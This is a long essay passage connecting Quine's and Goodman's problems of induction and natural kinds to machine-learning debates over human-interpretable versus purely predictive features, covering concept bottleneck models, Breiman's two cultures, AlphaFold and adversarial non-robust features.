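Biologists support the theory of evolution with inductive reasoning about fossils, breeding and genes, so using the theory to defend induction looks circular. Quine knew this but did not mind, because he denied that philosophers have a standpoint outside science from which to judge it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes his view that philosophy may make "free use of scientific findings".

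The argument fails against someone who doubts all induction, as Goodman's riddle shows. If some of our ancestors had sorted things by a version of grue whose *t* falls in the year 2100, they would have made the same predictions as their neighbours, eaten the same berries and left as many children, because they all lived before that date. Natural selection therefore cannot have favoured green over that version of grue. A biologist could reasonably answer that a brain that tracked dates of examination would be more complicated and so less likely to evolve, but this answer relies on what biologists have learned about brains by induction.

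Quine asked only how creatures like us, as science describes them, manage to predict better than chance. An explanation that uses science can be informative here because the evidence could have contradicted it. Biologists might have found that animals' sense of similarity had no connection with food, predators or anything else that affects survival.

The appeal to natural selection is circular, because it uses biology, which relies on induction, to defend induction. This matters little to an engineer choosing features for a classifier, who doesn't doubt induction and may use whatever biology is available. A more serious limitation is that selection could fit our sense of similarity only to the tasks our ancestors faced.

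Quine distinguished similarity from natural kinds in a note quoted in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek, 2025): "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." A naturalist who claims that human features track real kinds needs an account of those kinds, and Quine does not supply one.

### Why kinds allow predictions

Richard Boyd gave the best-known account of natural kinds in the 1990s. According to Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Boyd held that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. He called these "homeostatic property clusters", by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. Cows have hooves, a stomach with several chambers and a recognisable outline because they share ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. No single property has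 to be present in every cow. A calf born without a tail is still a cow, and most of what we know about cows will be true of it.

An animal's shape is a better guide to what it is than grass or a compression trace. The processes that give a cow its shape also give it its stomach, and they still operate when the cow is on a beach. Farmers put cows on grass, and a website's owner chose how to compress its pictures, but the cows would be the same if those choices had been different.

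In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), Ruth Millikan asks why something learned from one member of a kind should hold for the next. It holds for gold because every sample has the same inner structure. Members of what she calls historical kinds are alike because they were copied from one another or from a common model. Her examples include cats and a particular model of car. If one car of that model has a weak door hinge, the others probably do too, since they were built from the same plans. If nothing in nature explains the resemblance, predictions based on it succeed only by luck.

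Hilary Kornblith tried to connect the two halves of the naturalist's argument in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993). He argued that the world contains clusters of the kind Boyd described and that human minds have habits of inference that suit them. For example, people are quick to generalise from very few cases. Psychologists have treated this as a fallacy, but one or two cases are enough if the learner has picked out a real kind and a property that its members share. Kornblith also drew on experiments by the psychologists Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman, who taught young children one fact about a flamingo and a different one about a bat, then showed them a picture of a blackbird that looked like a bat. When told that the new animal was a bird, the children tended to expect it to be like the flamingo. So even small children can look past appearances when they know what kind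 of thing they are seeing.

Boyd's half of this argument is more secure than Kornblith's, but it doesn't by itself favour human features. A stretch of a cow's DNA belongs to the same cluster of properties as its shape, though nobody can see the DNA by looking at the cow. If being male or female affects blood vessels at the back of the eye, then a pattern in those vessels is causally tied to sex whether or not a specialist can recognise it. Boyd's theory supports using features with the right causes. The case for human-natural features also needs evidence that human perception picks out such features better than a trained network does, and this will vary from task to task.

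Valero challenges the naturalist by questioning whether a kind needs a mechanism at all. Critics have objected that chemical elements and fundamental particles are natural kinds, although no balancing process seems to hold their properties together. Others have tried to describe the clusters without saying what causes them. Matthew Slater compares the properties of a kind to three friends who like to go around together, so that seeing one is a sign that the others are near. Manolo Martínez changes the example to a love triangle, in which seeing one friend tells you nothing about the others, but seeing two together tells you that the third is absent. He thinks some kinds in genetics and neuroscience are like this, with properties that are informative only in combination.

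Valero concludes that how natural a kind is depends only on how projectible it is, that is, on how well it supports predictions about new cases. Even "things heavier than my head" supports a few predictions, though far fewer than "tiger". If he is right, a nameless feature is as natural as a familiar one that supports equally many reliable predictions, and those who favor using any predictive feature can call such features natural too.

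### Convex regions

Quine had failed to define similarity in logical terms. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors thought logic was the wrong tool and proposed using geometry instead. In his theory of conceptual spaces, the mind represents things as points, and two things are similar if their points are close together. The space for colour has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can reconstruct such a space by asking people how similar various colours look and placing the colours so that the distances match the answers.

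In this theory, a natural property is a convex region of such a space. A region $R$ is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, meaning that for all points $A$ and $B$ in $R$ and every number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the point $(1-\lambda)A + \lambda B$ is also in $R$. For instance, if two shades are green, every shade between them should be green too.

To test "grue", we need a dimension for the time of examination. Using invented numbers, let *t* be day 60, and let hue run from 120 (pure green) to 240 (pure blue), with the border between green and blue at 180. The table shows which combinations of hue and time are grue.

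| Hue | Day 55 | Day 65 | Day 75 | Day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 (blue) | not grue | grue | grue | grue (*B*) |
| 200 (blue) | not grue | grue | grue | grue |
| 160 (green) | grue | not grue | not grue | not grue |
| 120 (green) | grue (*A*) | not grue | not grue | not grue |

A third of the way along the straight line from *A* to *B* is a stone of hue 160 examined on day 65. It is green and nobody examined it before *t*, so it is not grue, and the region for "grue" is therefore not convex. The region for "green", the bottom two rows, is convex because a straight line between any two points in those rows stays within them.

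But in a space with a grue–bleen scale instead of hue, "grue" would pass the test and "green" would fail it. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) note in *Conceptual spaces* that Gärdenfors raised this worry himself in 1990, asking whether people could choose a space to make their favourite properties come out natural. He answers that we can't choose the space, because it comes from human psychology, which evolution and interaction with the world have shaped. His proposal makes Quine's idea more precise but relies on the same evolutionary argument.

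Convexity is also not enough to make a property natural. Black sits at one tip of the space of colours, and if we cut that tip off, the rest is still convex. "Non-black" therefore passes the test, although it is one of the predicates that give rise to the raven paradox.

Scholz thinks the theory gives us no reason to trust our predicates beyond their past success. Convexity describes how people represent things, and he argues that only a claim about how the world is organised could explain why such representations succeed. Scholz and Vosgerau add that the theory cannot distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones, since people can represent a fictional concept as neatly as the concept of a cow. This objection seems right about justification, but the theory still helps describe which features people share. Some researchers now train networks so that distances between their internal representations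 match human similarity judgments.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, applies convexity to measurement rather than to the mind. He wants to explain why scientists prefer some theories to others that fit the data equally well. Simplicity is the usual explanation, but it depends on the language in which a theory is written. Anyone can define a new symbol, Ξ, that contains a whole theory and write the theory as "Ξ = 0", which is as short as a law can be.

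Scorzato replies that such a formula leaves out how anyone would measure Ξ. A statement of a theory must include a set of quantities that people can measure directly and use to define the other measurable ones. A single direct measurement must give a central value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may show 20 °C give or take one degree, but no single reading is "either about 20 °C or about 30 °C". Ξ usually fails this requirement, and so does grue when someone treats it as directly measurable. The complexity of a theory is then the length of its shortest formulation, among those that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. A theory of grue emeralds is longer because it has to mention colour and time separately.

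Scorzato offers this as a description of how scientists choose theories, and does not claim that the theories they choose are more likely to be true. This account also supports the case for natural features less than Gärdenfors's version does. Software can read a file's compression setting as a number with an ordinary margin of error, so a rule based on the compression trace would pass the measurement test and could be very short.

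### Where innate similarity gives out

Quine acknowledged limits to his own argument. "Color is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles," he wrote (discussed in Khalidi 2013, *Naturalizing Kinds*). People readily group things by colour, yet colour hardly figures in the laws of physics. Quine attributed this readiness to colour's usefulness in gathering food. Noticing colour helps an animal find ripe fruit, but our ancestors' survival did not depend on understanding particle physics.

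Medical images raise the same problem. Our ancestors' survival never depended on reading X-rays or photographs of the retina, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to think that the features a doctor can see are the ones that predict best. The argument is much stronger for photographs of large animals in daylight, but even there, selection favours usefulness over accuracy. A rabbit that runs from every moving shadow is often wrong about the danger, but running helps it survive.

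Quine also expected each maturing science to eventually replace our innate, general sense of similarity with an exact one of its own. Chemists would compare samples by their molecules, and biologists would compare organisms by their ancestors or genes. People once counted whales as fish. Zoologists class the marsupial mouse with kangaroos because of its ancestry, even though it looks like an ordinary mouse. A supporter of the predictive view can fairly ask why a network should keep to a sense of similarity that scientists are giving up.

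Khalidi accepts most of this but denies that natural kinds disappear as a result. Biologists first defined vertebrates by the backbone, which anyone can see in a skeleton. They now define the group by common descent and include some animals that have no vertebrae. The revised category supports more predictions than the original did. Khalidi considers the categories that scientists refine in this way to be the natural kinds. He also expects everyday categories to survive where they serve different purposes from scientific ones.

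The vertebrate case suggests a reply for defenders of natural features. Biologists replaced a visible feature with one that takes training to recognise, but they could state the new feature, argue about it and test it on new animals. No one has examined a weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values in this way. This reply weakens the original position, however, because it no longer requires features that people find natural from birth, only features that they can come to understand.

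John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a short file in the SAILDART archive, that AI must solve some philosophical problems to succeed but that others "must be evaded". He put Quine's problem in the second group. A baby takes a black raven as evidence that ravens are black, and has no trouble with green leaves because it cannot formulate the statement that non-black things are not ravens. McCarthy suggested giving a robot a similarly limited language for its hypotheses, inside a larger language with full logic. He left open what the limited language should contain, which is most of the difficulty.

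McCarthy also doubted that colour is the most basic feature for people. Children learn colour words late, despite their parents' efforts, and find "apple" easier than "yellow". He suspected that the ability to pick out separate objects is innate or develops very early. If so, the shape of the animal may be more basic for people than the colour of the ground.

### Features people can check

People have to supervise the systems they build, which is a reason to prefer features they can recognise, even if evolution gave us a poor set of them. A farm gate might be built to open for cows and stay shut for camels. If it relies on the animal's shape, the farmer can look at a picture it got wrong and see that a post hid the animal's head. She can explain the mistake to a neighbour, move the camera, and expect trouble in fog. If the gate relies on a trace left by image compression, it may stop working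 when the camera's software updates, and nothing she could see in the pictures would have warned her or would help her repair it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Many developers build a network that nobody understands and then use a second program to explain its decisions. Rudin objects that the second program cannot be completely faithful to the network, because if it were, it could replace the network. An explanation that matches the network in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones.

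Rudin also disputes that understandable systems have to be less accurate. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS, which can use more than 130 items of information, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She describes a short rule that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. A defendant who knows this rule can check whether the court has his age and record right, and can object to the use of age and sex.

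Features natural to humans are easier to obtain in this example than from images, because age and number of offences are already columns in a table, with names that people understand. A photograph consists of pixels, and someone has to derive named features from them.

Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to make networks rely on features natural to humans. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues set out the modern form in 2020. The first stage of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a short list of scores for concepts that people have chosen. The second stage, $f$, computes the answer, $f(g(x))$, from those scores alone. To train the first stage, people must label the training images with the concepts as well as the final answer.

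Suppose the concepts are "horns", "short neck" and "hump", and the second stage computes

$$2 \times \text{horns} + 1.5 \times \text{short neck} - 3 \times \text{hump},$$

answering "cow" if the result is positive. For a cow in front of a round hill, the first stage gives 0.8 for horns, 0.6 for a short neck and 0.9 for a hump. The total is $1.6 + 0.9 - 2.7 = -0.2$, so the answer is "camel". A person who looks at the scores can see that the hill has passed for a hump. She sets that score to 0, the total rises to 2.5, and the answer changes to "cow".

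Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species. On the X-rays, their models predicted the severity of arthritis at least as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network was wrong about 18% of the time, compared with about 20% for a concept model whose two stages were trained together and about 24% for one whose stages were trained separately. Correcting a few concepts by hand clearly improved the predictions.

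A score can contain information about more than the feature it is named for. Hump scores of 0.02 and 0.04 both mean "no hump", but if the first stage tends to give 0.02 to pictures from one website and 0.04 to pictures from another, the second stage can learn to tell the websites apart. Researchers call this leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score images on whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used only these scores to tell odd digits from even ones in images that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both questions was "no" for every image, so the scores should have been useless, but they predicted whether the digit was odd or even well above chance.

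Leakage makes the system harder to correct, because changing the hump score also removes any other information the second stage was using from it. The first stage has a related problem. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues, also in 2021, examined which parts of an image affected each concept score and found that these often did not correspond to the concept. A score labelled "hump" might depend on the sand. The bottleneck names the second stage's inputs but does not restrict which pixels the first stage uses to predict them.

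Researchers have reduced leakage but not eliminated it. One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on. Marton Havasi and colleagues found in 2022 that this lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and proposed a separate channel for the missing information. The channel makes the leak visible, but people still cannot read what passes through it. In 2025 Enrico Parisini and colleagues introduced measures of leakage that predict how a model will behave when someone corrects its concepts. Under every setting they tried, they found substantial leakage in a popular variant that gives each concept a list of numbers. Antonio Almudévar and colleagues argued in the same year that the usual training never creates a real bottleneck, because rewarding a score for predicting a concept doesn't keep other information out, so they add a penalty for the extra information.

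The loss of accuracy after rounding may be unwelcome to naturalists, because if a network does better with information outside its list of concepts, the list is missing something predictive in the image. Sometimes an expert could add the missing concept, but in other cases there may be no word for it.

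## The case for any feature that predicts

Supporters of the predictive view would let a network use features that are not on the experts' list of concepts, as long as its answers stay accurate on new cases. A statistician, a computer scientist and a philosopher of medicine each reached roughly this position from experience in their own fields. Quine's essay also contains the material for a more general argument.

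### Accuracy before understanding

Leo Breiman worked for thirteen years as a freelance statistical consultant. For one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency needed him to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments it breaks into, to determine whether it contained chlorine. He built a decision tree, a branching series of yes–no questions, from 25,000 compounds of known structure and tested it on another 5,000. It was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

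When Breiman returned to university life in 1980, he found that almost every article in the statistics journals began by assuming a formula for how nature had produced the data. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data-modelling culture, which he estimated at 98% of the profession, choose a formula, estimate its coefficients and read them as facts about nature. Breiman objected that these conclusions are about the formula, and may be wrong if the formula describes nature poorly. Those in the algorithmic culture treat nature's workings as unknown. They look for any function that predicts the outputs from the inputs, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out cases.

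One of his examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted measurements, lowered this only to 17.4%. Its coefficients made measurements 7 and 11 look the most important, but using only those two raised the error rate to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

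Breiman's own method, the random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees that differ by chance, and its error rate was 12.3%. He tested which measurements it relied on by shuffling the values of one measurement at a time among the patients and checking how much the errors increased. Shuffling measurements 12 and 17 increased them the most. The two are highly correlated, and a forest that used either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. The forest therefore gave better information about the disease than the method doctors could read, even though nobody could follow the forest in detail. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

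These examples support features without names less than they might seem to. Doctors had chosen and named all 19 measurements, but nobody could follow how the forest combined them. Breiman wrote the 1,500 questions for his chlorine tree after researching what chlorine looks like in a mass spectrum.

Breiman also reported a difficulty for his own advice. He trained a small network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and got 32 different solutions with about the same test error. Each gave a different picture of how the inputs affected the output. So high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's picture of nature is right, because an equally accurate model may give a different one.

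### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, concludes from seventy years of AI research that researchers keep making the same mistake. They build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that can use more of it does much better.

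He gives four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, people once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but networks that learn their own features now perform much better.

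Sutton's lesson is about what people should build into learning systems, which might still discover human features on their own. His examples therefore count against designing a network around "horns" and "hump", but not against preferring a network that learns to use them. In his examples, success also means winning games or scoring well on benchmarks. It doesn't matter if a chess program wins by a method that people find strange, because the rules of chess don't change.

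The vision example is less clear-cut than the others. Sutton himself says modern networks still use convolution, which treats every part of an image alike. Within weeks, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had designed convolution into the networks because they knew an object stays the same when it moves across a picture.

Later work favoured Sutton on this point. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge about images than a convolutional network. The transformer did worse when both learned from about a million pictures, but caught up and then did better when they learned from 14 million to 300 million. However, designers who remove a built-in assumption to gain accuracy may also remove protection against a shortcut, and they won't find this out from a held-out test. In the experiment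 with stars and moons, convolution would have prevented a network from relying on position.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London defended accurate but opaque systems in medicine against critics who said that doctors should not rely on a diagnosis nobody can explain. He argued that doctors have always relied on treatments nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.

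Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that testing whether something works matters more than explaining why, at least in fields where scientists know little about causes, as is often true in medicine. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people can understand it, some patients' health will suffer.

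In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this an argument from consistency: doctors should hold learning systems to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. The comparison is fair, but by those standards a good score on a test set is not enough. In a drug trial, researchers decide at random who gets the drug, so a difference between the groups shows what the drug does, whereas a held-out test shows only that a system's answers match the labels in one dataset. London accepts this and asks for trials that compare a system with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients.

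London also discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network was right about who would die under the usual care, and that it would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who could do without that care. He would restrict each system to the exact task it has been tested on.

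This is sensible, but it is easier to follow when the feature has a name. Doctors noticed the problem with asthma because they knew what asthma was and how hospitals treat it. If the network had rated patients by an unnamed pattern in their X-rays, doctors would have found it much harder to notice that the network was measuring the treatment patients would get. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical systems that lack explanations.

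### Quine's reasons, applied to machines

London and Breiman defend particular tools. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) sets out a more general argument for the predictive view, using Quine's own premises. It goes roughly as follows.

1. No learner can generalise without some prior sense of similarity.
2. The reason to trust the human sense of similarity is a practical one. It helped our ancestors make predictions that kept them alive.
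3. This is a reason to start from human similarity, not to keep it. Quine expected mature sciences to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind" bit by bit.
4. If another starting point led to better prediction and control, the same practical reason would justify using it.
5. Trained networks may provide such a starting point, since they can explore features that human evolution never tried.

Buckner thinks that even Quine would probably have accepted relying on any features that predict if doing so made science more productive. That seems right, since someone who trusts human similarity only for its results has no reason to reject an alternative with better results.

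Natural selection tested our ancestors' sense of similarity on food, predators, shelter and one another, through many changes of climate and habitat. A network's features may have passed a test only on pictures from the same collection as its training data. Given these records, a practical person would trust the human sense of similarity to recognise animals in unfamiliar places, and might trust the network to sort more pictures from the collection.

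However, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes the similarity that replaces innate similarity as one "determined by scientific hypotheses". Zoologists who class the marsupial mouse with kangaroos, for example, can explain why with the theory of common descent. A network supplies a new way of grouping things but no theory to explain it. The grouping might still be a good place for scientists to start, which is all this argument is meant to show.

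### Colours people cannot see

Buckner argues that a pattern can be real even if no person can perceive it, and gives the example of tetrachromats, animals with four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes where most people have three. Many birds are tetrachromats, so a patch of feathers that looks dull to us may look vivid to a potential mate.

Suppose a bird had the same three kinds of colour-sensing cell as we do, plus one that responds to ultraviolet light. (The numbers here are invented.) Two feathers both produce readings of 40, 55 and 30 in the three shared kinds, so people see them as the same colour. The fourth kind reads 10 for one feather and 70 for the other, so the bird sees a difference that we can't see however long we look.

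Male and female blue tits look much alike to people, but Hunt, Bennett and colleagues reported in 1998 that males' crowns reflect more ultraviolet light and that females prefer the males with the brightest crowns. A classifier with an ultraviolet camera could use the difference in reflectance to sort the birds by sex. A person checking its work with ordinary photographs would see no basis for its answers and might wrongly suspect a shortcut.

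The ultraviolet crown shows that a feature can be real even if people can't see it, but it doesn't show that any other particular invisible feature is real. Biologists think the crown is real because they can measure it with an instrument that works quite differently from a bird's eye, and because they can block the ultraviolet light and see whether the females choose differently. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that photographs also contain predictive features that people can't see, but researchers know about those features mainly through the networks that use them.

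Buckner adds that colour makes it hard to separate what is in the object from what the observer contributes. The feather reflects ultraviolet light whether or not a bird is looking, but which feathers count as the same colour depends on the cells in the observer's eye.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape from the order of the amino acids is difficult because so many shapes are possible. If each of 100 links in a chain could take only three positions, there would be $3^{100}$ possible shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Scientists had models based on the energy of different shapes, and people could understand these models, but they were often inaccurate. Some philosophers used folding as an example of a property that nobody could ever explain from the physics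 of the parts.

Protein-shape prediction has an unusually good test, a competition called CASP. Every two years, its organisers give entrants the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet made public, so no one can look up the answers. In 2018, DeepMind's network-based system, AlphaFold, entered for the first time and won. Its developers reported accurate shapes for 24 of the 43 hardest test cases, compared with 14 for the next best method. In 2020, Buckner used this result as his main evidence that networks might succeed in science by using features people cannot grasp.

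Buckner suggested that these features might be "interaction fingerprints", a term from work by Pablo Gainza and colleagues. He speculated that the fingerprints might resemble the non-robust features in photographs. Both are complicated, spread over the whole input and useful for prediction. The link to folding was weaker than he made it sound, because Gainza and colleagues started from proteins that had already folded. Their network learned patterns in small patches of a protein's surface, from properties such as curvature and electric charge, and used them to predict what the protein would bind to.

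Judged by its predictions, AlphaFold has been an extraordinary success. At the end of 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 at CASP, which for many proteins is close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, drugs and other molecules. That year two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, claimed to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with unfamiliar drug-like molecules, though it did not publish its method.

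It is less clear that AlphaFold 2's success depends on features people can't understand. AlphaFold 2 compares the protein with related sequences from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one changes into a larger one, the protein may no longer hold together unless the other changes too. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together. It takes a computer to find this pattern in thousands of sequences, but the reason for it is easy to state. Biologists were using it to predict contacts before AlphaFold existed. When AlphaFold 2 has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, its accuracy falls considerably.

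It is harder to say what else the network has learned. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold 2 could distinguish good candidate shapes from bad ones even without the related sequences, which suggests that it has learned something close to the physics of folding. Other results suggest memorization. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that can switch between two shapes. The models predicted both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven that were not.

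Two further experiments bear on Buckner's comparison with adversarial examples. Sumit Kumar Jha and colleagues (2021) made small changes to amino-acid sequences that should hardly affect the real protein, but RoseTTAFold, a system similar to AlphaFold, sometimes predicted a completely different shape. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) found the opposite fault. They replaced every amino acid lining a molecule's binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the molecule in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still tended to put the molecule in the pocket. So these systems share some weaknesses with image classifiers, although this doesn't show that interaction fingerprints are the cause.

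Buckner proposed that if people could use a pattern found by a network to produce a result they intended, this would be strong evidence that the pattern is not just a by-product of the network. In 2023 Gainza and colleagues used surface fingerprints to design new proteins that would attach to four medically important targets, including the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. When they made the proteins in the laboratory, several attached strongly to their targets in the way the researchers had planned, and this did not depend on anyone finding the fingerprints intuitive.

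### Prediction without understanding

Many scientists want more from a theory than correct predictions. The statistician Bradley Efron wrote in a comment published with Breiman's essay that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes." Breiman replied that science has always moved from simple models to complicated ones. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's physics, and physicists accept it anyway. But physicists can write down the equations of relativity and work out what follows from them in unobserved cases, which nobody can do with the vote of a hundred decision trees.

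Buckner takes the objection seriously. If people can never grasp a feature, then an explanation in terms of that feature will probably never give them the feeling of understanding that many philosophers regard as the goal of science. He replies that this feeling is only one of several things that make an explanation good. He takes the list from the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, who in 2010 distinguished five:

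- *non-sensitivity*, meaning that the explanation still holds when background conditions change
- *precision* about what it explains
- *factual accuracy*
- *integration* with the rest of what scientists know
- *cognitive salience*, or how easily people can grasp and use it.

Only cognitive salience obviously requires features that people can understand. A scientist could accept less cognitive salience in return for greater precision and accuracy.

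The trade is harder than it looks from the list, because the other qualities often depend on someone knowing what the feature is. To connect a feature with the rest of biology, a researcher has to say something about how it relates to genes or chemistry, which is easy for covarying positions in proteins but not for a weighted sum of ten thousand pixels. In principle, non-sensitivity doesn't require anyone to understand the feature, but a tester who doesn't know what the feature is won't know which background conditions to change.

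Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the usual obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence linking the model to the thing it models, not the model's opacity. Doctors have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. A network meant to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs lacks such evidence, and a complete description of its calculations would not supply it. Sullivan's argument fits a moderate version of the predictive view, which allows features that nobody can name, provided there is outside evidence that the input carries the right kind of information.

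Eamon Duede (2023) points out that scientists often use an opaque network to get an idea and then justify the idea by other means. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. They checked which inputs mattered most, guessed a formula, found it was wrong, corrected it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't mention the network, so readers don't need to trust the network to accept the result. This answers the objection for mathematics and for any science with an independent way to check results. It is less helpful to a hospital that wants to act on a network's answer today.

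### "Predicts" means "has predicted so far"

Goodman's riddle is a bigger problem for the predictive view than the lack of understanding is. People can observe only that a feature has predicted well so far. Every grue-like rival that will fail tomorrow has also predicted well so far, so the rule "use whatever predicts" gives no way to choose between them.

Breiman's critics raised a practical version of this problem. The statistician David Cox noted that people often want predictions about conditions unlike those in their data. He asked what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Records of current practice provide only indirect evidence about that, and Cox thought such predictions very uncertain without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, warned that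 a high score on a test sample doesn't guarantee good results later, because conditions change. Breiman agreed with him too, and recommended collecting new data in the new conditions and refitting the model.

This is good advice when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. But in Hoadley's example, a lender predicts whether customers will fall badly behind on their payments in the next six months, so it takes half a year to find out that a model has stopped working. New data also cannot solve Goodman's problem, because they too will fit a rule that changes the day after the last observation.

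A supporter of the predictive view can reply that everyone has this problem. "Green" has also only worked so far, and evolution fitted our sense of similarity to the past. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that human features are certain to keep working. But people who know why a feature predicts have a reason beyond its past success to expect it to keep working. They know that a cow's shape comes from its ancestry and growth, and that standing on a beach changes neither. Someone who relies on an unidentified pattern in the pixels has no comparable reason to expect it to work on photos of cows at the beach.

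Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, describes how data can supply such reasons. He argues that large language models learn without any assumptions about language itself, by a method that scientists have used since the Middle Ages. A scientist varies one circumstance after another and sees which ones affect the result. Enough text from enough different contexts provides similar variation, so training can separate the words that affect what comes next from those that merely happened to be nearby. In the same way, if the cow pictures came from many websites with many compression settings, the trace would stop predicting the label and training would no longer favour it, even if nobody knew the trace existed.

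Varied data are probably the predictive view's best protection, and they work equally well for features without names. But they can't rule out a feature whose link with the label held in every source.

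## Experiments on predictive features that humans do not see

The advice to use any predictive feature matters most if ordinary data contain some that people miss. Researchers have looked for such features in photographs indirectly, by altering the photographs, training new networks on them, and checking what the networks learned.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, describe two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit faults in the network, such as a heavy weight on a feature that doesn't help classify new photographs. Better training would remove them. In World 2, adversarial examples exploit features that do help classify new photographs, so a network without such faults could still be easy to fool.

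### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define the two kinds of feature by how they behave under attack. As before, $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $f(x)$ is the value of the feature for the picture $x$. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is *useful* if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive.
- It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each picture, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[\min_{\delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)] > 0$.
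- It is *useful but non-robust* if the first average is clearly positive and the second is negative.

An invented example shows how a feature can be very predictive and still easy to reverse. In it, each picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. On average, each pixel in a cow picture is 0.0045 brighter or darker than the midpoint between cows and camels, and each pixel in a camel picture differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. Nobody would notice this. But a feature can add up all these differences by giving each pixel a weight of 0.02, positive where cow pictures are brighter and negative where they are darker. Its usefulness is then $10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.0045 = 0.9$. If an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, its usefulness falls in the worst case to $10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times (0.0045 - 0.01) = -1.1$. The animal's outline might be just as useful,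 and such small changes would hardly affect it.

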